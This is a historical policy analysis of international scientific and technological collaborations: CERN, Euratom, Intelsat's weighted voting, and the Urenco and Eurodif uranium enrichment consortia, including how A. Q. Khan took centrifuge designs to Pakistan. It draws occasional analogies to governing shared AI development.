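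Kowarski also gives a European reason for avoiding reactors. Governments would readily spend money on atomic energy, but the subject "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The physicists therefore looked for a field outside the taboos on uranium fission but near enough for its successes to benefit national programmes. So CERN's purely scientific character was partly a way to attract money that governments were spending for other reasons. But The Scientist's *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, a review of the official history, notes that Raoul Dautry, who ran the French atomic energy commission, was among those who found a programme of particle physics too narrow.

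Krige replied to Schopper that he had never meant to settle who deserved the credit, and the two accounts are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. American approval mattered because European governments had feared that Washington would obstruct any nuclear laboratory on the continent. But Rabi failed to get money from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and Europeans planned and paid for the laboratory themselves. American strategy explains why the United States allowed and encouraged CERN, but it does much less to explain why twelve European governments wanted it.

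### Euratom's exemption for defence

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (Euratom) in Rome on 25 March 1957. Euratom's task was to create the conditions for nuclear industries to grow quickly. It would carry out joint research. A supply agency would have first option on the ore and nuclear fuel that members produced, and the exclusive right to sign contracts to supply these materials. Inspectors would check that users did not divert material from its declared purpose.

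Some of this resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but Euratom left national governments and companies to run the mines and reactors. Its rules also covered research information whose disclosure could harm a member's defence interests. Each member would say how strictly to protect the information, and the strictest grading requested would apply. One cautious government could therefore restrict access for everyone, whereas CERN has to make its results available even if a member wants them kept secret.

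The sharpest difference is in Article 84 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Inspectors may not treat material differently according to its intended use, but their checks "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" once special processing for that purpose has begun. For example, Euratom can follow plutonium from a French reactor while it is in civil use, but must stop if France declares that the plutonium is for defence and starts to process it for a weapon.

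| | CERN | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Particle physics | Civil nuclear energy |
| Access to results | Open to everyone | Shared among members, with security gradings where defence is at stake |
| Military work | None by CERN itself | Members may do their own, outside Euratom's inspections |
| Votes in the Council in the 1950s | One per state | More for larger states on many questions |

Euratom's safeguards therefore make it harder for a member to secretly take civil material for a bomb, but they do not prevent it from making one openly.

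### The French bomb, and a plan to share the cost

France needed the exemption because it was already working towards a weapon. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* describes American estimates of France's progress. Construction at Marcoule, the main plutonium site, was under way by 1954, and the French began a second centre at Pierrelatte in mid-1957, within months of signing the Euratom treaty. The CIA estimated the plutonium from Marcoule at 15 to 25 kilograms by mid-1959 and expected a steep rise.

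France tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. That December, according to documents in CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom*, it passed a law to create and finance a nuclear strike force. By October 1966 a vice-president of the European Parliament, Eduardo Battaglia, was speaking of Euratom's failure. The French military programme can explain only part of that failure, since the member states also preferred to build up their own civil nuclear industries.

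France briefly considered using its neighbours' money to pay for some of its nuclear plant. The contacts began with conventional weapons. In January 1957 German officials toured French military research sites in western France and North Africa to see which ones the two countries could share. According to American papers at the National Security Archive, the Germans were most interested in anti-aircraft missiles, a new tank and anti-tank weapons. The two countries agreed almost at once to cooperate closely on armaments. British and American diplomats grew uneasy over the summer as they learned more, and in August an American atomic energy official sent the State Department a paper on the subject, enclosed with the *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel* (1957).

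Italy then joined, and in November 1957 the three defence ministers extended the cooperation to nuclear technology. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of an enrichment plant in France. By the usual account, France and West Germany would each have paid 45 percent and Italy 10 percent. The location suited West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. France would have got an expensive plant for less than half its cost.

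It is still unclear how far the three governments meant to go. An enrichment plant can supply reactors as well as bombs, so we cannot tell from their agreement to pay for one whether the Germans and Italians expected weapons, fuel or only technical knowledge. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and soon ended the nuclear part of the arrangement, before the partners had to settle the question.

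His decision fits the earlier example of a leader that does better by building alone. France was on course to be the only one of the six with a bomb, and a joint plant would have put that at risk. Francis Perrin, a senior figure in the French atomic energy commission and an early supporter of CERN, later advised his government on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center, he urged France to affirm publicly "its constant policy since 1958" of helping no other country to make them, though he acknowledged that France had sought help with its own.

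### CERN breaks with Russia

CERN stayed in contact with Soviet physicists throughout the Cold War, and Russia later had observer status at the Council. The Council suspended that status in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2023 it decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, and the Russian agreement expired in November 2024. Scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments, though Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay.

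No article of the Convention deals with a partner that goes to war, and the ban on military work covers only what CERN does itself, so the Council had to make a political choice. It condemned the invasion as contrary to the peaceful purpose for which Europeans founded the laboratory. Ukrainian scientists had called for CERN to cut ties with Russia from the start of the war. Their supporters pointed out that the agreements tied CERN to state institutions and that many Russian university heads had publicly backed the invasion. In an article on whether AI safety research needs its own CERN, Chatham House cites the 2022 suspension as evidence that a council of states can protect an institution against the actions of one government.

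Members of the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists that includes several particle physicists, make the opposing case in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). They argue that science should remain independent of foreign policy, and that joint research keeps people talking when their governments are enemies. When CERN excluded Serbia and Montenegro in the 1990s, it was carrying out a binding decision of the UN Security Council, and they object that there was no such decision this time. They also expect lasting damage: CERN has lost money and expertise, many of the excluded scientists say they would not come back, and some may now turn to military research.

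The paper gives no figures for the last of these warnings, which is only a possibility. The historical comparison is stronger, but it does not show that the CERN Council was wrong, because Russia could veto any UN mandate against it in the Security Council. CERN has also not cut all ties with Russia. It still works, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based at Dubna in Russia.

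The dispute also shows that open publication gives outsiders only part of what CERN offers. Physicists in Moscow can still read every paper CERN publishes, but they have lost access to its machines, daily work with colleagues and training for their students, all of which the Council can grant or refuse.

### Pressure on civilian laboratories

Rearmament in Europe has raised the same questions inside CERN's member states. Many German universities and research institutes have a civil clause, a commitment to do only civilian and peaceful research. The practice goes back to the Technical University of Berlin, which reopened in 1946 after serving the Nazi war effort. Japan's national science council made a similar pledge in 1950.

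Governments began to question the separation in 2024. In January the European Commission issued a white paper in favour of more research with both civil and military aims. In March the German research ministry proposed closer cooperation between civilian and military institutions, with funding to encourage it. The same month, an expert commission that advises the German government suggested ending the separation altogether. In June the directors of DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether its restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate, and opponents there started a petition. The Commission's rearmament plan of March 2025 promised that European innovation funds would invest in dual-use technologies.

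Supporters of the change argue that the threat to Europe is now serious and that separate programmes waste money and talent because civil and military technologies overlap so much in fields such as AI and quantum computing. Two leading German science bodies also hold that academic research shares responsibility for protecting the democratic order and can no longer be done purely for its own sake, according to Altmann and colleagues, who disagree.

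Critics reply that military money would bring secrecy and drive away foreign partners, and they fear it would come out of civilian budgets. The Japanese council faced a similar argument after the defence ministry began funding university research in 2015. Two years later it reaffirmed its pledge because, it said, the programme involved too much government intervention. It also asked for more money for civilian fields in which researchers could work independently and publish without restriction. The objection to secrecy is harder to answer than a general appeal to peace, because a laboratory that accepts secret work has to decide who may enter which building and read which file. CERN's founders chose their field largely to avoid such decisions.

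CERN's ban on military work is better protected than most. A university can usually drop a voluntary commitment by itself, but amending the CERN Convention requires written acceptance from every member state, so one government could keep the ban in place. CERN's budget has no such protection. Altmann and colleagues expect civilian research to lose money as European governments raise defence spending from about 2 percent of national output towards 3.5 or even 5 percent, and CERN depends on those same governments for almost all its income.

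## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001: shares and votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, sold a service, unlike CERN, whose results physicists everywhere can read, whoever paid for them. Its members jointly owned the first global network of communications satellites, which carried telephone calls, telex messages and television between continents. A member's share of the costs, and most of its voting power, depended on how much it used the network.

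An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), led the project. Congress provided for the company in a 1962 act. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat and, in the early years, managed the satellites for all the members.

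### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the network by itself. Comsat had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the partners signed anything, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar 2025), which was written with William MacAskill for the research group Forethought. (The study offers Intelsat as a model for jointly developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.) European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough, so they lacked the leverage that a credible rival would have given them.

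Washington's reasons were mainly political. Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. Satellites that served developing countries would also spread American influence, but imposing the system on other countries would have undermined that influence.

American officials also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building its own satellite network. AT&T was working on satellites at medium altitudes, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. It had little commercial reason to reach beyond the busy routes between America and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they worked with simpler ground stations.

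The Americans did need some foreign consent. The country at the other end of each link had to build a ground station or let an American company build one. An international body in which every country had one vote also decided which radio frequencies satellites could use.

To move quickly, the United States negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delay and expected poorer countries to demand equal votes. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The terms favoured the United States, but Europe accepted them because they were temporary. The members would negotiate a permanent agreement a few years later, by which time everyone expected European technology to have improved.

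### What 61 percent could do

The partners signed the first agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic determined the quotas. According to Hadshar, these forecasts included domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, such as calls to Hawaii, which raised the American figure.

The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists nineteen prospective members with their shares. Comsat had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. All fifteen European members together had 30.5 percent. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

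A committee of the larger members, and of smaller ones that grouped together, governed the system. If it could not agree unanimously, ordinary business needed a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat had alone with its 61 votes, as long as enough other members attended. Fourteen more important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5. The other members had 39 votes between them, so nothing could pass without Comsat.

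If Canada, Australia and Japan supported Comsat's choice of satellite type, the European members could together delay it by sixty days but not prevent it. Comsat at first needed 12.5 votes beyond its own. The three countries had 8.5, which brought Comsat's total to 69.5, 4 too few. But if the committee was still divided after sixty days, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes from other members. The same rule covered budgets, contracts and launches for the early satellites, up to basic global coverage.

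New members would dilute everyone's quota, but the agreement limited them to 17 percent in total, so Comsat could not fall below about 50.6 percent. Their arrival could weaken Europe, because once they held about 4.4 percent, they and the three non-European allies could together give Comsat the 12.5 votes it needed without any European support. Hadshar notes that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously, though that may only mean that members could predict how a vote would end.

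Comsat's role as manager added to its influence. It proposed the budgets and satellite designs, invited bids and signed the contracts, although it needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. The other members could ask it for information and nominate technicians to help assess designs, but they still depended heavily on a manager that was also their largest partner.

### The permanent agreement

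Members began negotiating the permanent agreement in 1969 and opened it for signature on 20 August 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) separates the states from the operators, which were the telephone administrations or companies that states chose to invest on their behalf. States met in an Assembly to consider general policy, and operators met separately to set general rules on charges and access. Both bodies gave each member one vote and required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance.

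A Board of about twenty governors ran the satellites, with each governor representing a larger operator or a group of smaller ones. Their votes were weighted by investment share, which now depended on actual use instead of forecasts.

Matching ownership to use made the finances easier to defend. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, and part of the charge went back to the owners as a return on their capital. Suppose that part totaled 100 across all members in a year. A member with 10 percent of the use and 10 percent of the ownership paid 10 and received 10. If it had owned only 5 percent, it would have paid 10 and received 5, and its partners would have profited from its calls. Regular adjustment kept each member's share of ownership close to its share of use.

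No governor could now cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any votes above that limit equally. The United States had supplied about 52 percent of the capital in 1972. On a Board of twenty, a governor with that share would have lost 12 percentage points of the vote, and each of the other nineteen would have gained about 0.6.

A major decision now needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But seventeen of the twenty governors could still overrule it, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

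| What the United States could do | 1964 rules, with 61 percent | Rules from 1973, at the 40 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pass ordinary business alone | Yes, if enough members attended | No |
| Pass a major decision | With 12.5 more votes, or 8.5 after sixty days on some matters | With at least three other governors and about 26.7 more points, or with all governors but three |
| Block a major decision alone | Yes | No, it needed three other governors |

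Comsat also lost its position as manager, though it kept a six-year contract to run the system, which ended in 1979. By the end of 1976 it had to answer to a director general whom the Board appointed. In Hadshar's reading, the United States had accepted less influence later in return for speed and control at the start. By the time the United States gave up its majority, the satellites were geostationary and the network had covered the world since 1969.

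### Who built the satellites

The 1964 agreement required Comsat and the committee to seek the best equipment at the best price, so votes did not decide where contracts went. Both considered members' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, a very weak form of fair return. American firms began with a large advantage because they had learned to build satellites on government programmes.

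According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States got none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth. The permanent agreement dropped the link to quotas. If several bids were equally good, Intelsat would choose among them to encourage worldwide competition.

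The rules on know-how were more generous, within limits. Members' firms could use the generated intellectual property (what the project's own contracts produced) without paying royalties. The committee tried to secure fair terms for a contractor's background intellectual property (what it had known beforehand), but only where a firm needed it to use the new work. The free licence covered only equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and their ground controls, and it excluded rockets. For example, a French company could use what it learned to bid for the next Intelsat satellite, but it had no free licence to build a competing one.

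### Symphonie and the case for Ariane

The gap over rockets mattered because the United States was the only Western country that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive that barred US agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems. Any government that wanted help with satellites or rockets had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. Johnson relaxed the policy slightly in 1967.

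That June, France and West Germany merged their separate satellite projects into one, Symphonie, and agreed to split the costs and contracts equally. According to the CIA, both countries wanted a stronger aerospace industry, more of Intelsat's contracts and a larger role in satellite communications. France also hoped to serve French-speaking Africa. The equal split contributed to delays because the partners had to reassign work several times to restore the balance. By 1970 the cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973.

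The partners planned to use a European rocket, Europa II, but in 1968 they also asked NASA, the American space agency, about launching the satellites. NASA replied in October that it would do so for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental and that any later commercial service would follow Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch anything that might compete with Intelsat. The Americans had some reason to suspect competition, since French officials had indicated that they saw Symphonie as the start of an operational system.

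Intelsat's members were meanwhile arguing over whether to allow competing systems. The United States had wanted a single global network and a binding way to protect it. The compromise, Article XIV of the permanent agreement, required a member planning its own domestic satellites to consult the Board about technical interference. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would also consider whether the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly could only make recommendations.

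But a country without a rocket could not ignore a recommendation if the United States chose to enforce it. In October 1970 a senior State Department official wrote that his government would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to vote against them to block a launch. Four months later, he wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under its original understanding and 52 under the new rule.

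Europa II failed on its launch in November 1971, and European governments cancelled it in April 1973. In July they approved a new rocket, Ariane. The United States eventually launched Symphonie, after France and West Germany confirmed in an agreement of June 1974 that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if that changed. ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1 / 1974* records the first launch, on an American Delta rocket, on 19 December 1974.

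Europe decided to build Ariane almost a year before the 1974 terms, so those terms cannot have caused the decision. The uncertainty since 1968 made it easier to argue that Europe needed its own rocket. But France had long wanted independence from the United States, and the failure of Europa II had left Europe without a launcher. Europe might well have built Ariane even if NASA had made a more generous offer.

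The United States had meant its policy to keep other countries within Intelsat, and Intelsat became one of Ariane's main customers. According to Arianespace (2020), which sells the launches, Galaxy 17 was the 38th Intelsat satellite launched on an Ariane rocket since 1983. By then, Ariane had launched more than 60 percent of the Intelsat satellites in service.

### Military users

Intelsat's peaceful-purposes clause applied only to specialised services, such as navigation or weather observation. Article III of the permanent agreement allowed members to use the satellites for these services "other than for military purposes", but put no such limit on public services, which included telephone calls, telex and leased circuits. An army could therefore lease a telephone line. This suited the US Defense Department, which, by Hadshar's account, wanted to use the civilian network for everything except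 classified messages.

Armed forces built their own satellites for classified messages. Article XIV did not require members to consult Intelsat about separate systems that served only national security. The clause was easy to respect because it denied the armed forces nothing important. Keeping military and civilian satellites apart did put the civilian side at a disadvantage, because American arms export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military programmes.

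### The Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union belonged to the UN telecommunications agency, so it was eligible to join Intelsat. But it had less need for an international network, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It would also have had little say in Intelsat, because votes were based on international traffic and an American company managed the organisation and could outvote the other members. The United States had arranged the early talks so that Moscow could not slow them down.

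In 1968 the Soviet Union proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, and its founders signed an agreement in 1971. Its seat was in Moscow, as Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* still provides. Each member had one vote, and under the text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1972), the governing board was supposed to seek unanimity. Formally, these rules gave small countries a better position than they had in Intelsat. Intersputnik still remained tiny. A telephone network's usefulness depends mainly on whom it can reach, and Intelsat already covered the world.

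### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It began to face competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones in the 1980s, including Eutelsat, which European telephone administrations had founded. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and during the 1990s cables took over Intelsat's business of carrying calls between two fixed points.

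Intelsat charged the same price on every route, which made competition harder to survive. Suppose a call costs Intelsat $2 on a busy route and $6 on a quiet one, and each route carries half its calls. It can charge $4 on both and break even. If a rival offers the busy route for $3, Intelsat must either match that price on both routes and lose money, or give up the busy route and charge $6 on the quiet one. Poorer countries paid less under this arrangement than they otherwise would have, but rich countries had less and less reason to support it once they had alternatives.

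The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American political motive. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company that would compete with it, and in 2001 its members privatised the rest.

### Did both sides gain?

Hadshar concludes that the United States and its allies both did much better than they would have if the United States had acted alone. In this account, the Americans got a global network within five years, ahead of a much smaller Soviet system, and gained influence in developing countries. The allies got access to the technology and a say in how the network developed.

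The evidence for the American gain is good on speed and coverage but weaker on influence. American films and television spread around the world for many reasons, and the study does not separate Intelsat's effect from the others. It is also hard to know how well a network owned entirely by Comsat would have done. Washington could have chosen geostationary satellites without partners and sold channels to foreign telephone administrations without giving them votes. Joint ownership probably made those administrations more willing to build ground stations and send their traffic by satellite, but this is a political judgement that the coverage figures cannot prove.

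The allies almost certainly did better than they would have only as customers. They received service, a return on their investment, some technical knowledge, and a stronger position in the second agreement than in the first. However, their firms won little work in the early years, and France and West Germany spent heavily to become less dependent on the United States, which suggests they cared about relative gains.

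Much of this success depended on the fact that a telephone network becomes more valuable as more countries join. Five countries have ten pairs that can call each other, and ten countries have forty-five. In the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to join, sharing made the technology worth less to the leader. If partners instead raised its value to the leader from 20 to 22 and cut the leader's cost from 12 to 4, the leader would gain 18 by sharing and only 8 by building alone.

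Intelsat could also measure how much capacity each member used and adjust its share to match, a method members could accept. This would be much harder with a scientific discovery or a weapon. Intelsat could sell a channel without revealing how to build the satellite, and user charges repaid the investors. A technology that is valuable because others do not have it would lack most of these advantages.

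Interim terms and weighted voting do not depend on a commercial service, so other projects could copy them more easily. Under Intelsat's bargain, the United States also gave up its majority after a few years, and the leader of another project might refuse to do the same. The United States could accept this because the network still served American purposes when other members had more votes, and because the US armed forces had their own satellites.

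## Uranium enrichment companies, from 1970: shared supply and leaked designs

A company that enriches uranium can sell fuel without sharing its technology, much as Intelsat sold telephone channels, but the machines that make the fuel can also make the material for a bomb. From the 1970s, two European consortia tried to share the fuel. Urenco also gave its three member states the technology, and an employee of a Dutch subcontractor took the designs to Pakistan. Eurodif kept the technology in France, and one of its shareholders, Iran, never received any fuel.

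Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a weapon needs about 90 percent, according to Business Today's *Iran may transfer enriched uranium to third country*. Enrichment raises the percentage by removing other uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the others leaves 7 in 175, or 4 percent, which is enough for a reactor. Removing about 167 more leaves 7 in roughly 8, which is close to weapons grade. More than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms have therefore been removed by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. A real plant also loses some uranium-235, but these proportions are about right.

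### What three governments agreed at Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. They expected nuclear power to grow quickly and wanted a European source of enriched fuel when most of it came from the United States. On 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo. The UK Government published it as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

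Each government, or a company it named, could take an equal share in the joint enterprises. Britain and the Netherlands still each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, own the rest. A Joint Committee with one representative per government supervises the companies, which must obey its directives. The committee takes every decision unanimously, and it must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of information, licences, equipment or material outside the three countries.

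Unanimity suits Urenco's export decisions better than it would have suited Intelsat, where disagreements about a satellite caused delays that cost all the members money. When Urenco's members disagree about an export, the technology stays where it is, which is safer if one of them has doubts about the buyer.

The treaty also protects members against hold-up. Urenco must do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries. If it lacks the money for new capacity, the customer's country can cover the shortfall, and Urenco must then fill the order. A member may leave after ten years, with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, weapons and inspection continue until the governments agree on replacements. The members also spread the plants across the three countries. Urenco has enriched uranium at Almelo in the Netherlands since 1973 and at Gronau in Germany since 1985, according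 to junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, and it has a British plant at Capenhurst.

The peaceful-purposes clause treats the members unequally. All three must ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a state without nuclear weapons acquire them. The treaty defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the restriction covers the Netherlands and West Germany but not Britain. The joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons", but no article explicitly forbids Britain from using centrifuges in a weapons programme of its own.

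### How Khan took the designs

The Joint Committee could veto a transfer only if somebody asked for permission, and Abdul Qadeer Khan passed on centrifuge designs without asking. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked on centrifuges for Urenco's Dutch partner. He was supposed to have only limited access to secret work, but he was soon visiting the plant at Almelo.

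India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and within months Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. That autumn FDO lent Khan, who knew Dutch and German, to the Almelo plant for just over two weeks to translate German documents on a more advanced centrifuge for the Dutch side. Frits Veerman, an FDO photographer and a friend of Khan's, grew suspicious after seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors.

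FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975. In December he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the authorities had considered arresting Khan and that the CIA had asked them to keep watching him instead. This is one participant's recollection, and little documentary evidence has ever supported it.

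Khan had the designs of a Dutch centrifuge and a German one, and he knew which European firms made the parts. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistani buyers ordered steel tubes, valves and electrical equipment from some of the same firms, often legally, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than components. In 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The laboratory was making highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

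In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* points out that Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow use the same basic technology as Urenco's plant in Gronau.

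Pakistan would probably have sought a bomb without Khan, since Bhutto had started a weapons programme before receiving his letter. Its engineers spent years getting the stolen designs to work, but the designs saved them much of the early research, and nobody could take the knowledge back. A thief can copy a design and leave the original in place, and the same is true of the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make up a trained system).

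National projects leak too, as Soviet spying on the American bomb project showed, but the partnership made Khan's theft easier. He got his best opportunity because one member's design had to be translated for another member's engineers. The treaty had an annex on security and a common classification system, but in practice one careless subcontractor could expose the secret.

### Selling machines as closed boxes

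Urenco later sent its centrifuges abroad under a black-box arrangement, which keeps the design of equipment hidden from its host or user. The manufacturer builds the centrifuges in its own workshops and sends its own people to install them. The plant's staff control the flow of gas from outside the sealed casings. The casings can stay sealed because a good centrifuge can run for decades without maintenance, and the operator can leave a failed one in place.

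In 1992 the three governments signed the Washington Agreement with the United States, which allowed Urenco's technology to be used in an American plant. Urenco eventually built one near Eunice, New Mexico. A further treaty, signed in Cardiff in 2005, brought in France. Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano now each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company, which makes the centrifuges. France uses these centrifuges in the plant that replaced Eurodif's.

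A sealed casing protects a centrifuge's design, but a host government that seized the plant could still connect the machines differently and enrich the uranium further without opening any of them. It would then struggle to replace broken machines or build a second plant, so the seizure would be worth less to it than to a country that also had Khan's drawings. The arrangement therefore works best in a country that its suppliers already trust. The United States had nuclear weapons long before Urenco arrived, so seizing the plant would have given it nothing new.

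A country that uses centrifuges but cannot make or repair them depends on the supplier for every expansion, so the supplier could demand better terms.

### Eurodif and its Iranian shareholder

France had chosen a different method, gaseous diffusion, which it already used at Pierrelatte to enrich uranium for weapons. A diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the barriers are the hardest part to make. In 1973 France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif to build one very large civilian plant at Tricastin, in southern France. It opened in 1979, and at full capacity it used the electricity from up to three nuclear reactors.

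The partners' shares entitled them to enriched uranium in proportion to their investment, but not to knowledge of the barriers. This was close to one of Buchanan's clubs, but it left the partners exposed to hold-up because all the consortium's plants were in one place and the host government controlled the technology and the export licences.

Sweden withdrew from Eurodif in 1974, and the shah's government in Iran took over a share of about 10 percent the following year. Iran held this share indirectly, by owning 40 percent of a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant.

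After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying for enrichment. Eurodif claimed compensation for the broken contract, and Iran demanded its loan back. When Iran revived its nuclear plans and asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. The dispute became entangled with the Iran-Iraq War and the French hostages held in Lebanon. France repaid part of the money in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments settled the rest in December 1991. By the usual estimate, Iran received about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. It kept its indirect shareholding but got no uranium. Accounts differ on whether it still had any legal right to uranium after the settlement.

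Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. Their case is weaker than they suggest, because Iran broke the contract first and had no working power reactor to use the fuel in. But Iran had paid for a share of the output, and the dispute showed that its shares could not secure delivery once the French government objected. Belgium, Italy and Spain, which stayed on good terms with France, had no such trouble before the plant closed in 2012.

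| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Several countries | One site in France |
| Who knows the technology | All three member states | France |
| What went wrong | A subcontractor's employee copied the designs | A shareholder did not receive its product |
| Who was harmed | Mainly countries outside the consortium | The shareholder |
| Could the partners repair it? | No, because copies remain abroad | Partly, by returning the money |

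Eurodif's failure did much less damage than Urenco's to efforts to prevent new nuclear states. Eurodif refunded Iran but left it with a grievance, while Urenco's leak helped Iran get centrifuges. Eurodif's failure still did harm, because each time a supplier refuses fuel, other countries have a stronger reason to build their own enrichment plants.

### Two aims that pull apart

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, took up this problem in June 2004, four months after Khan's confession. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts how countries might share enrichment and other sensitive plants. The group delivered its report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, in February 2005. The group wanted stronger assurances against the spread of weapons while "preserving assurances of supply and services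 around the world", as quoted in the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

These two assurances were the experts' main criteria. They also asked where a plant would be located, who would have access to its technology, how much the partners would share in running it and what special inspections it would need. Urenco scores well on supply, because each member has the technology and governments own two-thirds of the company, but it scores badly on access to technology. Eurodif scores the opposite way on both. A black-box plant with several owners scores between the two, and how well it does depends mostly on the host.

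The experts set out five approaches, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The mildest was to strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts. Others included fuel reserves guaranteed by the IAEA and new plants under joint ownership. All were voluntary, because many countries regard enrichment as a right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA later opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019. The bank can help a country whose supplier withholds fuel for political reasons, but only if that country is willing to buy fuel rather than enrich its own uranium.

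### The consortium that Iran and the United States discussed

Iran offered foreign companies a part in its enrichment programme as early as 2005. The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when Iran and the United States were negotiating through Omani mediators. Under the 2025 proposal, Iran would own an enrichment plant jointly with neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the partners would share the fuel.

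Iran and the United States had different plans for a joint enrichment plant. According to press accounts at the time, Iran wanted the plant on its own territory. The American proposal, which Oman delivered at the end of May, would have moved enrichment out of Iran, at least once the joint plant was ready. If the plant were in Iran, the neighbours could have watched the work closely, but Iran would have kept the machines and the trained engineers if the partnership collapsed. A plant elsewhere would have returned Iran to its position in Eurodif, as a shareholder waiting for another government to approve a delivery.

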